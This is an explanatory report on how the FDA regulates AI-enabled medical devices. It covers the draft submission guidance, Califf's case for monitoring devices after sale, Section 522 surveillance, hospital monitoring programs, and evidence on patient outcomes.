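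The FDA's reasoning partly supports them. One of its main arguments for more documentation is that users cannot see how a model works, but it also notes that a simple decision tree is generally easy to follow. The FDA's other arguments apply to simple models too. A regression built on one hospital's records can reflect practices particular to that hospital, and its accuracy can change when the patient population changes. Exempting simple models from the advice on test data and monitoring would remove protection against problems they share with neural networks.

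The amount of extra work is also hard to judge from the draft's length. The FDA suggests that companies may already have some of the documents in their quality systems, and says it will take a risk-based approach to testing. But it does not say which items makers of low-risk devices could leave out. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) suggested basing this on how much the model influences a decision and what happens if the decision is wrong. The FDA had already used both measures in a draft guidance on AI in drug regulation. They would be a better basis for reducing paperwork than the type of model, since a simple formula can guide a dangerous treatment.

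The same association argued that the draft did not explain what companies should submit when they build a device on another firm's general-purpose model. These companies may not know what data the model was trained on. For cloud providers in that position, the association wrote, "the focus should shift to performance results rather than data transparency." The difficulty is real, but good results are less convincing if nobody knows whether the test cases were in the model's training data. A company could reduce this doubt by testing on records created after the model was trained. The FDA (2026) took up generative AI separately in a discussion paper that August.

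The American College of Radiology (2025) wanted manufacturers to do more after sale, objecting that the draft "encourages, but does not require, post-market monitoring". It asked for set triggers for further analysis, support for local validation and clear ways to tell users about drift. In return, it suggested that the FDA require less before sale, for example by dropping some reader studies. This would offset part of the added work, but it would also remove a direct test of whether doctors do better with the software. The college also recommended third-party registries, and it has an interest in the outcome because it runs one.

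Other professional groups were more favorable. The American Medical Association welcomed the advice on labeling and urged the FDA to finish the guidance, according to Eglovitch. The medical informatics association AMIA (2025) praised the draft as comprehensive but asked for clear guidelines on updates and continuous learning. The manufacturers later argued that existing quality systems were enough for monitoring, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

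### Has the FDA finalized the draft?

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had planned to publish the draft by September 2024 but missed that deadline, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). After the change of administration, an executive order required the withdrawal of ten rules or guidances for each new one, and the FDA lost staff who worked on guidance. The order and the staff losses had frozen the development of new guidance by April 2025, as Al-Faruque reported in *AdvaMed* (2025).

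The freeze cannot explain the whole delay, since the FDA reissued its guidance on change plans that August. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, meaning it would finish the document only if resources allowed. On October 1, 2026, the agency moved the guidance to its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency has missed such targets before, so this is more a stated intention than a reliable date.

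A final version will need at least some changes because the draft cites quality system rules that the FDA replaced in February 2026. The agency had said it would update those references. Manufacturers may already face some of the questions covered in the draft. The FDA based its recommendations on its experience reviewing AI devices, and its reviewers can ask for additional information whether or not the guidance is final.

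## Who can check AI devices once they are in use?

No single group can fully check an AI-enabled device once it is in use. Hospitals hold the patient records that would show whether it still works, manufacturers understand the model, and the FDA can order studies. Califf made this problem the center of his public argument about medical AI. He said that the period after a product goes on sale mattered more than the review before it, and that health systems would have to do much of the checking, although he knew of none that could.

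### How did Califf make his case?

Califf described the problem on May 8, 2023, in a speech to a symposium on patient engagement, *Patient Empowerment in the Digital Health Era*. He said that an accurate algorithm was unlikely to stay accurate in practice, so someone had to measure its performance throughout its life. According to The Rheumatologist, he added that nobody was doing that yet.

That August, Califf sounded more satisfied with the FDA's own role. He praised its device center for its approach to predictive AI, which estimates something specific, such as a patient's risk of a disease. But he warned that algorithms would "go off course" unless someone measured outcomes over time, according to the Alliance for Stronger FDA's *Commissioner Califf Talks About AI*.

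In a talk on January 31 of either 2023 or 2024, Califf proposed that the FDA and industry develop standards together, that the FDA enact them and that a consortium do the monitoring, according to Pink Sheet's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight At FDA Will Require Continuous Algorithm Validation, Califf Says*. On March 5, 2024, he supported the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, in *Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf* (2024).

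Califf and two FDA colleagues, Haider Warraich and Troy Tazbaz, made the argument most fully in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, published in the medical journal JAMA online in October 2024 and in print in January 2025. They wanted repeated local monitoring to be central to the development of medical AI. But they wrote that the effort "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme" and that neither developers nor clinicians were fully equipped for it, MedTech Dive reported. They said a hospital would need an information system comparable to the monitoring of a patient in intensive care, according to RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*.

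Califf was blunter at the HLTH conference in Las Vegas that fall, where he said he didn't know of a single US health system that could do the necessary validation (Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*). He repeated the claim in an interview at a 2024 cardiology conference and added that "we probably have some bad algorithms out there already". He said the FDA could not oversee every algorithm, so health systems had to take responsibility for ongoing validation (HealthExec's *FDA commissioner urges health systems to strengthen AI quality oversight*). In a JAMA interview that November, he spoke of accountability shared among regulators, developers and health systems (ReachMD's *FDA Commissioner on the Challenges of Regulating AI in Healthcare*, 2024).

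Califf's view that AI models need continuous measurement hardly changed between 2023 and 2024. In May 2023 he left open who should do it, but by late 2024 he was putting most of the emphasis on health systems.

In September 2026, at the RAPS Convergence conference in Charlotte, Califf said that regulations "need an update". He also recalled working as a student on an early database that followed heart patients for life, according to RAPS's *Califf says regulations ‘need an update,’ sees AI assistants in regulatory future*. Few hospitals can do the same for the patients their AI tools assess.

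### Do AI devices get worse in use?

At the time of Califf's 2024 interview, the FDA had not yet authorized a large language model, and most of the AI devices it had authorized were locked, meaning their algorithms did not change with use. For those devices, the risk came from data drift and from use in new places. Nina Kottler, a radiologist at Radiology Partners, told HealthExec that some technical changes may matter more than differences in patients' race and ethnicity. Califf, though, sometimes talked as if medical AI generally changed itself. "You put it in place and then it changes," he said in the interview, referring particularly to generative AI.

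The best-known failure is the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). *The potential for artificial intelligence to transform healthcare* notes that several studies found the model's accuracy varied between sites and declined over time because of data drift. The FDA had not authorized the model, so its record is weak evidence of how well FDA review works.

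Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 authorized devices, 6% of which had been involved in recalls. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and recalls that early may well reflect faults present from the start. Overall, there is good reason to test a model locally before relying on it. The evidence is weaker for Califf's broader claim that accurate models are unlikely to stay accurate, because nobody has measured how often authorized devices become less accurate.

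### What can the FDA order manufacturers to do?

Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to order a manufacturer to study a device after it goes on sale. The agency can issue the order when it authorizes the device or any time afterwards, according to FDA's *Postmarket Surveillance Under Section 522* (2022). The manufacturer must then actively collect and analyze data, instead of waiting for someone to report an injury.

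The power covers only devices in class II or III, the two higher-risk classes. FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies* and the training company ComplianceOnline list four grounds for an order, of which a device must meet at least one:

- Its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.
- The FDA expects significant use in children.
- Surgeons implant it for more than a year.
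- It sustains or supports life outside a hospital or similar facility.

Most AI software would have to qualify on the first ground. A program that looks for strokes probably would, but one that only makes scans faster might not.

Time also limits Section 522 surveillance. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to start the study, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 522 Postmarket Surveillance Study Guide*. The FDA can order up to 36 months of surveillance, and generally needs the manufacturer's agreement for more. A company that used all this time would finish more than four years after the order. It might have replaced the model several times by then, and even an unchanged model could start to drift the year after the study ended. Section 522 is therefore better suited to answering a specific question about one device than to permanent monitoring.

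The FDA also lacks the staff to use this power widely, which the agency has acknowledged, according to Coleman and Pencina's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank. The scale of the task also supports Califf's view. If each of the 1,357 devices authorized by December 2025 were in use at 100 hospitals, checking every device once at every site would take more than 135,000 evaluations.

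Hospitals need not be the ones to check AI devices in use, because the FDA could require manufacturers to do it and then inspect their records. Califf drew a comparison with food safety, where farmers have to follow FDA rules between inspections that may be five years apart. A farmer produces the food, so the nearest equivalent in medical AI is the manufacturer, not the hospital that buys the product.

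### How much can hospitals do?

At least one health system has since built much of what Califf said was missing. In *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (2025), Keyes, Callahan and colleagues describe a framework that Stanford Health Care now uses for both traditional and generative AI. Staff monitor three things:

- System integrity: whether the software is running without errors, and whether changes to other hospital systems have affected it.
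- Performance: whether it stays accurate as medical practice and the input data change.
- Impact: whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

Each tool's plan specifies what to measure, when to review the results, and who must respond and how, which can include withdrawing the tool. Keyes and colleagues warn that health systems with limited resources will struggle with the effort and cost.

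Other large academic centers are building similar systems. Vanderbilt has designed one to track AI tools across its health system, with performance dashboards and a page for each model, according to Vanderbilt University's *Human-Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence Monitoring System* (2025). Duke Health added an AI flag to its existing system for reporting safety incidents. When someone flags an event, an AI specialist investigates it with the clinical and technical staff responsible for the tool. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, present the flag as a way to avoid burdening frontline staff with a separate system. Somebody still has to notice that AI was involved, which they say is difficult because many of these tools are invisible to patients.

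Other health systems have much less in place. Bryan Health, one of the systems in the same paper, has separate groups that review clinical, security, legal, quality and data risks before it adopts a tool, but it was still working out how to monitor tools afterwards. Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centers, has its data team validate new products but still relies partly on outside studies. Its chief medical officer for virtual care, who had received 22 emails from AI companies in one day, told Axios that smaller systems could hardly sustain the work.

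Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use AI, and often no clear division of responsibility between hospitals and vendors. They drew on a workshop and conversations with experts, so they cannot say what share of hospitals has these problems. But the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) also says that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring, and Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. Califf's claim is now too strong for a center like Stanford, but it still fairly describes the typical hospital.

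Money would not solve all of this. Califf blamed "culture and data hoarding" for keeping records in separate systems. A hospital may never learn that a patient was diagnosed with cancer elsewhere after its own software found no sign of the disease. He said that during the pandemic it was easier to get data on vaccine effectiveness by calling Israel, which holds its health data centrally, than by collecting it from US states.

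### How many devices have evidence on patients' outcomes?

A model can be accurate without making patients healthier. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for public evidence on patient outcomes for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They took trial numbers from the FDA's public summaries, looked up those trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and searched the medical literature.

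| Public evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial mainly measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect result, and only nine reported any results by subgroup. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe the trials as prospective, although their breakdown lists four as retrospective.

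The search would have missed studies that companies never registered or published, and trials that the FDA's summaries did not mention, so finding only three does not prove that nobody tested the other 1,354 devices. The researchers also did not compare AI with other medical devices, many of which also reach the market through the 510(k) pathway without a clinical trial.

Even with these limits, the result gives Califf a reason to want more measurement after sale. It also weakens his claim that the premarket phase is not the "big deal", because some of the missing evidence could have come from trials before sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing on diverse existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards to measure outcomes. They concede that the company may replace the tested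 version before the trial ends. Change plans that let companies update their models more often would make this more likely.

### Why can a model seem to fail when it hasn't?

Even a hospital with complete records can misread them, because doctors act on a model's predictions. Suppose software flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 60 of them would without treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of those 60 from deteriorating. Another 20 patients whom the software did not flag also deteriorate.

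| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged patients who do not | 40 | 70 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent share of alerts that are correct | 60% | 30% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 75% | 60% |

The model has not changed, but it looks much worse in the records because it helped doctors save 30 people. If the company retrained it on these records, the model could learn that patients like those 30 were at low risk and stop flagging them.

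A model can also get worse without changing the measured share of correct alerts. Suppose only 40 of the 100 flagged patients would now deteriorate without treatment. Staff are tired of false alarms and respond to fewer alerts, so treatment prevents deterioration in only 10. The hospital again sees 30 patients deteriorate, so the measured share stays at 30% even though both the model and the care have declined.

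Researchers call this effect performativity, and *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) treats it as a problem of cause and effect. A hospital can get a baseline by first running the software without showing staff the alerts. Later it can record which patients received treatment and compare them with similar patients who did not, though doctors usually have reasons for treating one patient and not another. Withholding some alerts at random would give a cleaner comparison, but it is hard to justify once staff believe that the alerts save lives. The problem is smaller for software that detects something already present, such as a tumor on a scan, because later treatment does not change whether it was there.

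*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out that late or missing diagnoses are a problem for both kinds of software. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes formal statistical tests to decide when a hospital should intervene, but lists the shortage of confirmed diagnoses as an open problem. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that tested 50 stable models every month, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, would have about 30 false alarms to investigate each year.

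### Who should be responsible?

The disagreement is mainly about who should pay for this work and who should answer for a failure. Califf did not excuse manufacturers. According to the JAMA article, regulation "begins with responsible conduct and quality management by sponsors", the companies that develop the products. But in his public remarks he put more emphasis on hospitals' responsibility, because a model has to be validated where doctors use it and hospitals have the data.

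The American College of Radiology, which represents doctors who use many of these devices, wanted the FDA to require more monitoring from manufacturers. There is a good case for this, because the manufacturer profits from the device, can correct the model and can compare results from many hospitals, while a small hospital may see too few patients to notice a decline in performance. But the college does not think departments can leave everything to vendors. Christoph Wald, who chairs its informatics commission, told HealthExec that departments "need to monitor the performance". Manufacturers' associations have urged the FDA to rely on existing quality controls.

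Joyce and colleagues suggest that vendors disclose known risks and any updates that might affect safety, and that each hospital name the people responsible for monitoring a tool and deciding whether to stop using it. They also want policymakers to consider legal protection for hospitals that share information about failures, since a hospital may otherwise fear that its report will become evidence in a lawsuit.

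CHAI proposed a network of independent "assurance labs" that would validate models and evaluate them over time. The labs would have no commercial ties to the companies whose products they tested. They would help hospitals that have no data scientists, but a lab would still need a hospital's own patient data to find problems specific to that hospital.

Coleman and Pencina argue for a narrower system because they think monitoring every device would raise costs, favor rich hospitals and delay useful products. They would focus on devices that can give different outputs for the same input and could cause meaningful harm, and leave the rest to existing safety processes. A device that adapts to new data would periodically repeat the tests from its original FDA review, less often if its results stayed stable. For a device whose design involves randomness, as in many generative models, hospitals would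 collect data on errors and safety events from patient records. Hospitals using the same device would pool summary results in a registry, and the FDA would set general goals. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join voluntarily, partly to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

The registry is the most useful part of the plan. Pooling data lets hospitals notice trends that none of them could see alone. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that combines results for certain AI tools and reports back to each hospital.

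Coleman and Pencina's criterion for choosing devices is less convincing because it could leave out locked models, which are also vulnerable to data drift. Repeating the original tests would not reveal drift, because a locked model would get the same score on the same cases. They do allow for tests on hospitals' own data and acknowledge that local conditions matter. It would be better to choose devices by the harm an error could cause, whether or not their outputs vary.

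When a hospital builds its own model, it is both the developer and the user. Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner who introduced the 2019 proposal, has called on Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use. He wants the law neither to treat them as commercial devices nor to leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

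### What has the FDA done since Califf left?

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which measures and data sources people relied on and what should trigger a response when performance changed. Commenters had asked the agency similar questions before its 2021 action plan, so it had made little progress on them in more than four years.

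The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper took up generative AI, which is harder to monitor. A sepsis prediction can be checked against whether the patient develops sepsis, but a summary of a doctor's notes has no later diagnosis to compare with. Califf and his colleagues had warned in JAMA that a model writing such summaries could add diagnoses that nobody discussed during the visit. To find these errors, someone has to compare the summary with what the doctor and patient said. US and UK regulators were still working on frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.
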